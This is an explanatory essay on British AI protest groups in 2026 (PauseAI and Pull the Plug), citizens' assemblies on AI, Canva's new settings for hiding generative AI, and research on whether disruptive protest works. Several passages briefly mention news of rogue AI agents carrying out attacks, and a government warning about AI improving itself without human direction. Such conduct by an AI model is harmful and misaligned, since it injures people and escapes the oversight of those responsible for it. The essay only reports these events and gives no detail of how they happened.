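PauseAI held its first British protest outside Google DeepMind's London office in 2023. According to Foot (2026), in *Extinction fear boost for Pause AI*, the only people who attended were Alistair Stewart, who organised it, and Joseph Miller, who now runs the British branch. By August 2025 the branch had persuaded more than 60 British politicians to sign an open letter accusing Google DeepMind of breaking its safety commitments, partly by not letting the government's AI Security Institute test a new model before release. Google gave the institute early access to a later model, though it is not clear that the letter was the reason.

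In February, PauseAI asked chief executives to support a pause "in principle", meaning that their company would stop developing more powerful AI if every other developer stopped at the same time and independent auditors checked that companies and countries kept to the agreement. The condition addresses competition, because no company would have to stop alone. PauseAI hopes that statements of support would lead to a treaty and an international agency that decides when developers can safely continue.

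Liz Kendall, as technology secretary, objected that a pause would let other nations exploit AI to Britain's disadvantage. PauseAI's *UK Technology Secretary overlooks risks posed by AI* replies that the group wants an international agreement, not a halt by Britain alone, and that the agreement would cover only the most powerful systems, leaving out AI built for a narrow purpose such as medical diagnosis. Getting other countries to join and comply would be difficult, but if they did, the agreement would answer Kendall's objection.

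PauseAI wants governments to pause AI development, while Pull the Plug wants a citizens' assembly to decide what to do and accepts that it might reject a pause. Pull the Plug addresses its demand to the British government instead of company executives, and the demand covers AI at work, at school and in public services as well as the most advanced models. A pause would let Canva keep selling its existing design tools and would not pay illustrators for past training, whereas a citizens' assembly could recommend payment.

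On the February march, each group dealt with this by keeping its own demand. PauseAI presented the day as a call for chief executives to support a pause. Pull the Plug's *March Against The Machines*, its sign-up page for the same event, asked the government to fund citizens' assemblies and did not mention a pause. Marchers who signed up through one group might have had only a vague idea of what the other wanted.

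The vagueness of the word "pause" also helped. The Extinction Rebellion volunteer wrote that the marchers wanted one "long enough for people to decide together what we are building". PauseAI wants a pause to last until experts agree that the most powerful systems can be built and governed safely, which could take much longer than a public discussion.

Both sides had doubts about the alliance. Miller wrote beforehand that people in AI safety usually favoured broad coalitions in theory but had misgivings about working with groups that did not emphasise existential risk. He had found Pull the Plug's organisers "very sincere and good to work with". The blogger sayyesdono thought speakers who talked about the dangers of superhuman AI were repeating the industry's hype. Lurken told Transformer that there were "good points on both sides" and that campaigners did not have to choose between present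 harms and unlikely but very serious future dangers.

PauseAI's British branch takes a more strategic view of present harms. In its review, it calls fears about jobs or autonomous weapons important in themselves and "a good stepping stone towards confronting the risk of extinction". An illustrator might reasonably object to her income being treated as a step towards somebody else's main concern. The arrangement worked for one afternoon, when nobody had to choose between the demands. It would be harder to maintain if the government offered to meet only one of them.

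By September, PauseAI needed less help attracting attention. Foot reported that tens of thousands of people had signed up within days of the news about rogue AI agents and the warnings from Anthropic's researchers. On 15 September, probably the day of Canva's event, PauseAI supporters protested outside Downing Street about the danger of extinction.

### How a citizens' assembly works

A citizens' assembly usually has about 50 to 150 members, according to the Institute for Government's *Citizens' assemblies*. Six House of Commons committees commissioned the best-known British example, Climate Assembly UK, to consider how the country should reach net zero greenhouse gas emissions by 2050. The organisers sent letters to 30,000 households in 2019, and fewer than 2,000 people offered to take part. A computer then selected 110 of them so that the group resembled the population in age, sex, education,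 ethnicity, region and concern about climate change. Without that last criterion, the assembly might have consisted mostly of people who were already worried.

Over six weekends in 2020, members heard from experts and campaigners, questioned them, discussed the options in small groups with a trained facilitator and voted in secret. Parliament published their report that September.

An assembly on AI could work the same way. For example, members might hear from an illustrator, an AI developer and a copyright lawyer before voting on whether developers should need permission to train on published work. This would have an advantage over an opinion poll because members would answer after spending hours on the subject and hearing the strongest objections to their first reaction.

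Others had called for a citizens' assembly on AI before Pull the Plug did. Parallel Parliament's *Hold an urgent Citizens’ Assembly on AI and enact its recommendations* records a petition with the same demand, which closed in September 2025 with 85 signatures. This is weak evidence that the public was uninterested, because most petitions fail because few people hear about them, but there was clearly no existing mass campaign for Pull the Plug to join. The University of Edinburgh's *Citizens’ assembly key to giving public a voice on AI* describes a report that recommends a permanent assembly. It also cites a 2025 survey in which 60% of British adults felt they had no meaningful input into government decisions about AI, though people can feel that way without wanting an assembly.

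### What "binding" could mean in Britain

The most ambitious part of Pull the Plug's demand is that an assembly's decisions be binding. Britain's Parliament is sovereign, so it can make or repeal any law, and no Parliament can permanently bind the next. An assembly's decision could become law only if Parliament passed it or had given someone else the power to put it into effect.

The weakest way to bind the government is for ministers to promise in advance to carry out the result, as they did before the 2016 referendum on leaving the European Union. That referendum had no automatic legal effect, but Parliament carried out the result because ignoring more than 17 million voters would have been politically very damaging. An assembly of 100 strangers would put far less pressure on MPs.

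Parliament could instead pass an Act that obliges ministers to respond in a particular way. It did this for the 2011 referendum on a new voting system, which voters rejected. The Act wrote the new system into law beforehand and required a minister to bring it into force if voters approved it and new constituency boundaries were ready. This method suits a question with a few fixed answers, such as whether to require an opt-in for AI training, because Parliament can draft a law for each answer. If an assembly may recommend anything, nobody can draft the laws in advance.

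For open questions, an Act could require ministers to introduce a bill based on the recommendations by a set date. MPs could still amend or reject the bill, and a later Parliament could repeal the Act. "Binding" would therefore mean at most that ignoring the assembly required a public decision by MPs, which is still much more than the government owes to an advisory report.

### When governments acted on the results

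Ireland's assembly on abortion is the one usually cited as a success. The *Citizens White Paper*, a proposal for involving the British public in policy, credits it with leading to legalisation. The assembly had 99 members chosen to reflect the population, plus a chair. In April 2017, after five weekends on the subject, 64% of them voted that abortion should be available without restriction as to reasons. A parliamentary committee then examined the recommendations, the government called a referendum for May 2018, and about 66% of voters voted to remove the constitutional ban. Later that year, parliament passed a law allowing abortion.

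The assembly was never binding. It gave politicians evidence that voters might accept a change many politicians had been afraid to propose, and the referendum made the change possible. Campaigners had also worked towards it for decades, so the assembly was one cause among several. Referendums based on an assembly's ideas can still fail. In March 2024, Irish voters rejected two constitutional changes on family and care that had grown out of a later assembly, although the government had altered the assembly's proposals.

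Climate Assembly UK had less influence. Its members supported ending the sale of new petrol and diesel cars by 2030 to 2035, and in November 2020 the government chose 2030 for most of them. But ministers had been consulting on an earlier date before the assembly reported, so they might have made the same choice without it. On flying, 80% of members supported taxes that rise as people fly more often and further, but the government did not adopt a tax on frequent flyers, and in 2021 it announced a cut in the tax on domestic flights.

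Parliamentary committees had commissioned the British assembly, and ministers had never promised to follow it. In Ireland, the government and parliament had set up the process and agreed how they would deal with the results. That suggests a prior commitment matters a great deal, and it supports Pull the Plug's dislike of purely advisory assemblies. But the two cases also differ in scope, since Ireland's assembly dealt with one constitutional ban, while Britain's had to consider most of the economy.

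### Expertise, accountability and speed

Critics say that people chosen by lot know too little about AI to make binding decisions. A small British test of this came in 2023, when the campaign organisation Connected by Data convened the People's Panel on AI. The Joseph Rowntree Foundation's *Let's give people power over AI* describes the panel as 11 ordinary people who followed and discussed the government's AI safety summit and the events around it. Connected by Data (2024) concluded that members of the public may not immediately understand how algorithms work but quickly grasp how AI affects daily life.

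The organiser was judging its own project, and 11 people is a very small group, but the conclusion is believable for creative work. Members don't need to know how a diffusion model works to decide whether a company should ask before copying a picture.

They would find extinction much harder. The experts disagree, daily life offers little guidance, and people's estimates can change enormously with the wording of the question, according to the research in the previous section. Whoever chose the speakers and wrote the questions would strongly influence the result. An assembly might do better to decide how much risk the public should accept and leave estimating it to specialists.

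The second objection is about accountability, because voters can remove an MP who makes a bad decision about AI but not an assembly member who has finished serving. Supporters answer that juries also make serious decisions without facing election, and that assembly members have no campaign donors to please and no party to obey. Companies also have less time to lobby people who serve for only a few weekends. But a jury decides one case under a law that Parliament has made, while a binding assembly would help to make the law. Giving MPs or voters a final say would solve most of the problem, but it would make the assembly less binding.

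This objection is even stronger against an assembly that activists convene themselves, as Pull the Plug has promised to do if the government refuses. A British campaign held such an assembly in July 2025, with 85 people meeting over three days. House of the People's *The People's Charter* records that more than 1,000 people applied to the lottery, and that a grassroots movement set the programme. The members' demands included rent caps, higher taxes on wealth and an arms embargo on Israel. Ministers could easily dismiss such results as the organisers' politics, even if the members had reached them freely.

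Assemblies are also slow. Climate Assembly UK took about ten months from its first letters to its report, and in Ireland two years passed between the assembly's first meeting on abortion and a new law. AI companies can release several generations of models in that time. The University of Edinburgh's permanent assembly would not have to start from nothing for each new problem. Ordinary policymaking is not always faster. The government began consulting on copyright and AI in December 2024 and still had no preferred policy in August 2026.

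A permanent British assembly could, for instance, recommend conditions for selling AI in Britain, but it could not control training in California. In September 2026 the political theorist Hélène Landemore proposed a global assembly in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*. She argues that a body representing humanity, independent of AI companies and national governments, could slow the most advanced AI, which she says slogans would not do. A global assembly would suit the problem of extinction better than a British one. But no world parliament exists to turn its decisions into law, so governments would first have to agree to obey it, probably through a treaty much like the one PauseAI wants.

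## What followed in autumn 2026, and whether disruption works

Support for campaigns against AI had begun growing fast the week before Pull the Plug disrupted Canva's event. On 15 September Joseph Miller of PauseAI's British branch told Foot that after three years of steady progress "suddenly last week it has all completely changed". Miller credited Jacob Coxon, the researcher who had left Anthropic and warned of extinction. He called the figure in news reports, a 10% chance of extinction by the end of the decade, "somewhat optimistic" if development did not pause.

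People with no interest in extinction also had reasons to protest. Huck reported that by late October Microsoft had offered buyouts to 60,000 employees and Barclays had announced 5,000 job cuts. These events explain the autumn's larger protests much better than the Canva disruption, which no newspaper is known to have covered.

### Protests from September to December

On 17 September, about two dozen people held a "Stop the AI Race" rally outside Dreamforce, Salesforce's annual conference in San Francisco (Torrez, 2026, *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco*). Like Canva, Salesforce sells AI tools to businesses and is not a leader in building the most powerful models. A rally followed on 29 September at the developer conference in the same city of OpenAI, a more obvious target for anyone worried about extinction. Nothing on record connects either rally with Pull the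 Plug.

British creators had their own event, the Creators Emergency Summit, due to run from 9am to 4.30pm at Conway Hall on 13 October. It was a follow-up to what its organiser, Charting Gen AI, called a "highly successful inaugural event", and it invited creators to meet allies in law, politics and "ethical tech". An image on the ticket page apparently dates from 18 August, so the organisers were not reacting to the Canva protest. No account of the day has come to light.

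PauseAI held a rally on 21 November that it described as its largest so far, with around 1,000 people. The only source found is Mills, who does not name the city. If the rally was in Britain and the number is right, PauseAI was growing faster than before. Its British branch had estimated that attendance doubled about every seven months. At that rate, the 300 marchers in February would have grown to roughly 700 by late November, or half as many counting only PauseAI's share of the February crowd.

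The March Against The Machines on 5 December is better documented. Royle (2026), in *Hundreds march against the machines in demonstration against Big Tech*, described hundreds of people carrying giant puppets of Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg through central London. The article appeared in Socialist Worker, which openly sympathised with the marchers. They walked from the BBC's headquarters to Downing Street. Mills reported that police had made no arrests by mid-afternoon. "Hundreds" could mean 200 or 900, so it is impossible to tell whether Pull the Plug attracted more people than the roughly 300 who marched in February.

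Royle's report was mainly about data centres. Thirty-five people had come by coach from north Devon, where the company XLinks wants to build a data centre and a large battery store near Great Torrington. Cheryl, a farmer and local councillor, was worried about water after a severe drought. XLinks claims its cooling system would not drain local supplies. Hajera, from the campaign group Nijjor Manush, spoke against another data centre planned for the old Truman Brewery in east London. A student called Thea talked about graduating into a weak economy. Tom, from Pull the Plug, called AI "extractive capitalism at its worst".

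Creative workers were less prominent. Pull the Plug had invited people to sign up for a climate, anti-racist, LGBTQ+, trade union or student bloc, so an illustrator would have had to choose the trade union bloc or "Other". There was no bloc for people worried about extinction either, though Mills mentions placards that read "Stop AI before it stops us". The two complaints from Canva's event were evidently not the main themes of the group's biggest protest that autumn.

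### The citizens' assembly on AI

After the march, Pull the Plug held, or at least planned, a public meeting about the results of what a notice on its home page calls "the UK's first major Citizens' Assembly on AI". That notice is the only trace of the assembly found. It mentions a "democratic people's mandate" but not who organised or funded the assembly, how its members were chosen, or any of its decisions.

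The wording implies that the members had finished their work by early December. It is less clear whether Pull the Plug ran the assembly. On the same page, the group still says it will set up its own citizens' assembly if the government refuses to, which suggests that another organisation ran this one, unless the text was out of date.

The word "major" presumably excludes the 2023 People's Panel on AI, which had only 11 members. One cannot judge whether the new assembly qualifies without knowing its size. "Mandate" is a bigger claim. If the seats were filled by volunteers from the movement instead of people chosen by lot, the results would be closer to a campaign's manifesto. The meeting on 5 December could not make up for such a weakness, because it was for people who had just marched against AI and others who chose to come.

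### The government's response to AI risk

Andy Burnham had set out the government's position five days before the marchers reached Downing Street. He warned that AI could be near a tipping point where it improves itself without human direction (UK Prime Minister's Office, November 2026, *We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI*). Britain will hold the G20 presidency in 2027, and Burnham wants to use it to agree a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. He will also chair a new cabinet committee on AI.

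The compact is closer to PauseAI's concerns than to Pull the Plug's. Burnham accepted that losing control of AI is a danger that countries need to deal with together, though the compact would not pause anything. Its four subjects do not include consent or payment for people whose work trains AI, and the plan gives a citizens' assembly no say. Burnham also indicated that international principles should come before a British AI bill, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (December 2026). A parliamentary committee had called for such a bill in September, and the marchers wanted regulation too.

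Protesters may have had some influence on the international plan announced on 30 November, since PauseAI had been lobbying politicians for years. But the attacks by AI agents and the warnings from inside AI companies gave Burnham enough reason to act without pressure from protesters. The rally on 21 November was probably too late to have prompted the plan, and the December march took place after it was announced.

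### Canva's switches for AI

On 19 November, Washenko (2026) reported in *Canva will let users switch off most generative AI* that Canva was introducing settings to remove most generative AI from its app. The settings are free for users of both its free and Pro plans.

One setting hides Canva's generative tools, including Magic Expand, which extends a photograph beyond its original edges, and image generation through its chatbot, according to gen-ai.news' *Canva Adds Toggle to Disable Generative AI Features* (2026). The tools are on by default, and users can restore them at any time.

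The other setting reduces the number of AI-generated templates and graphics in searches and recommendations, but does not alter existing designs. According to TecStudio's *Canva libera controles para ocultar recursos de IA generativa e reduzir conteúdo* (2026), Canva acknowledged that a small part of its library consists of AI content it generated itself, such as abstract backgrounds and illustrations. That matters to contributors, because Canva does not allow them to submit AI-generated work but had been placing its own AI graphics beside theirs. When a customer chooses one of Canva's graphics, presumably no illustrator earns a royalty.

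לנגרמן (2026), in *Canva משיקה את AI Controls*, notes that this setting gives more prominence to designers and illustrators whom Canva pays for the use of their work. It could therefore bring contributors a little more money, depending on how many people find and use it.

The switches do not remove all AI. Background Remover, which cuts out the subject of a photograph, and Magic Grab, which lets users move an object within one, stay on because Canva considers them editing tools. gen-ai.news points out that this distinction is partly a matter of definition, since both tools use trained models to determine how individual pixels are changed. Collins (2026) warned in *'The choice should always be yours'* that the library filter would also let some AI content through.

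Canva's distinction is still useful in practice, because designs edited only with these two tools do not get an AI label in their metadata (the hidden information stored with a file). Social networks are therefore less likely to wrongly mark them as AI-generated. In the same month, gen-ai.news reported, the New York Times told freelance photographers not to install the latest Photoshop because its AI features could add such a label to their pictures without their noticing.

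The main limitation for the activists' purposes is that both settings change what a user sees in Canva, not what its models learn from. An illustrator can turn off the generative tools in her account, but a marketing manager who is happy with generated pictures will leave them on and still not hire her. The settings have almost nothing to do with extinction, though they might slightly reduce the use of models Canva rents from Anthropic and OpenAI.

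Canva said it was responding to requests from some creators who wanted to design without AI or limit its part in their work, and from some users who wanted an easier way to find things made by people. The company was not giving up on AI. It had released its image model Craft the month before and told the press that people had used its AI tools more than 38 billion times, compared with 16 billion by mid-2025.

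### Whether the protest led to the switches

No source connects the new settings with Pull the Plug. Foley treated the settings as overdue recognition of a backlash, but the backlash among artists and users is much wider than one protest.

The timing neither proves nor rules out a link. About nine weeks passed between the probable date of the protest and the announcement, which would be a short time to design and test a new system for a service with more than 265 million users. But administrators of business and education accounts already had similar controls, which Canva extended to individuals. If the administrators got theirs before September, Canva had done much of the work before the protest.

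Canva had other reasons to let users hide its generative AI features. It had already slowed its AI rollout because of problems with cost and quality. In September it launched ProSuite for professional designers, many of whom dislike generative AI, and letting them hide those features was an inexpensive way to make the software more attractive.

The change itself is further evidence against a link to the protest. If Canva had been responding to the activists, it would probably have announced something about training data or payment, not a way to hide buttons. Canva's silence about the activists is not conclusive, because it might not credit them even if they had influenced it. But users' complaints are enough to explain the change, and some evidence supports that explanation. The protest probably had little or no effect on the settings.

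### Research on disruptive protest

A protest can matter without winning an immediate concession, for example by changing public opinion. In *The Activist's Dilemma*, Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff (2020) tested how people react to extreme tactics, defined as actions that observers see as harmful to others, highly disruptive or both. They ran six experiments on movements including animal rights, opposition to Donald Trump and opposition to abortion. Participants learned about a protest, and the researchers varied how extreme it was. The extreme examples included blocking a highway and vandalising property.

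In all six experiments, people supported a movement less when its protesters used more extreme tactics. In five, they also supported its central cause less. Both effects held largely regardless of people's politics or previous opinion on the issue. The researchers argued that observers identified less with the protesters because they thought the tactics immoral and felt less emotional connection to the people using them. They called this a dilemma because the tactics that reduce support for a movement may also be the ones that get it noticed.

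Two of the same researchers then looked at what happens to other groups in the movement. *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) reports two experiments with 2,772 people, one about animal rights and the other about the climate. The researchers described the moderate group's aims and methods the same way throughout, and varied only whether the other group's tactics were radical or moderate and whether its aims were.

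People supported the moderate group more when the other group used radical tactics, such as property destruction or violence. Radical aims did not have this effect. The moderate group seemed more reasonable by comparison, although nothing about it had changed. This is a positive radical flank effect, in which a movement's more confrontational groups increase support for its moderates.

Ostarek and colleagues (2024) looked for the same effect outside an experiment in *Radical climate protests linked to increases in public support for moderate organizations*. In November 2022, activists from Just Stop Oil, which wanted the government to end new oil and gas projects, climbed gantries over the M25 motorway around London and forced the police to stop traffic. The researchers used surveys of the same 1,415 people before and after the blockades. Support for Friends of the Earth, a much more conventional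 environmental group, rose from about 50% to 53%. People who had become more aware of Just Stop Oil also tended to identify more with Friends of the Earth.

This is weaker evidence of cause and effect than an experiment, because the researchers could not randomly assign who heard about the blockades. The United Nations climate conference in Egypt was taking place at the same time, so someone who followed the news closely that month might have heard more about Just Stop Oil and also, for unrelated reasons, warmed to environmental groups in general. The result is more believable because it matches the two experiments. Several of the researchers, including Ostarek, worked for Social Change Lab, a British organisation that studies protest movements and advises activists.

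The findings are compatible because they are about support for different groups. A disruptive group can make itself less popular and still help its allies. Drivers stuck on the M25, for example, could easily come to dislike Just Stop Oil but think better of Friends of the Earth because its members stay off motorways.

The evidence on support for the cause itself is harder to reconcile. Feinberg and colleagues usually found that extreme tactics reduced it, but Social Change Lab found no loss of support for climate policies when it surveyed the public around an earlier Just Stop Oil campaign in April 2022, possibly because most British people had held opinions about climate change for years and a week of annoying news did little to change them. Participants in an experiment may have little to go on besides the description of the protest. Many people's views on how to regulate AI are probably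 less settled than their views on the climate, so disruptive protest could do more damage to the cause, or more good.

### How much applies to the Canva protest

None of these studies is about AI, and most of the tactics they tested were more extreme than interrupting a conference. What the activists did is unknown, but if they only shouted for a minute and left, observers might not consider the protest extreme. That would give observers less reason to turn against Pull the Plug, but the protest would also do less to make other groups look moderate.

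The bigger difference is publicity. Just Stop Oil's blockades were national news for days, while the disruption at Canva's event left almost no public trace. If, on a generous guess, 50,000 people in Britain saw a clip of it and 3% of them changed their minds, that would be 1,500 people, or about three in every 100,000 adults, which is too few for any survey to detect. Even the December march, which was not meant to disrupt anything, got more attention, including a report on a Telugu-language news site in India (Kumar, 2026, *ఏఐ వద్దంటూ రోడ్డెక్కిన జనం*).

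King (2008), in *A Political Mediation Model of Corporate Response to Social Movement Activism*, studied boycotts of American companies between 1990 and 2005 and found that companies were more likely to concede when a boycott received a lot of media attention. A company can ignore an interruption that its customers never hear about. Canva could ignore one more easily than a listed company because it has no public share price that bad news could lower.

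The people in the room certainly noticed the protest. If Canva's guests were mostly managers who hire designers, as the lunch invitation suggests, they were a small but useful audience. The experiments by Feinberg and colleagues give some reason to expect that the protest lowered their opinion of the activists. They might still have remembered the complaint about creative work, and a manager who found the interruption rude could have been more willing to listen to a photographers' association that asked politely for licensing.

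For that to happen, the manager would have to see Pull the Plug and the association as parts of one movement. The activists made this harder by also talking about extinction. A listener could have connected them with photographers and illustrators, with PauseAI, or with nobody in particular, and which group benefited from the contrast would have depended on that connection.

The protest may also have helped Pull the Plug in ways that surveys of the public do not measure. Activists who take part in a small action gain experience and get to know each other. The group might also have used a video of the protest to recruit people for December, though there is no evidence that it did.
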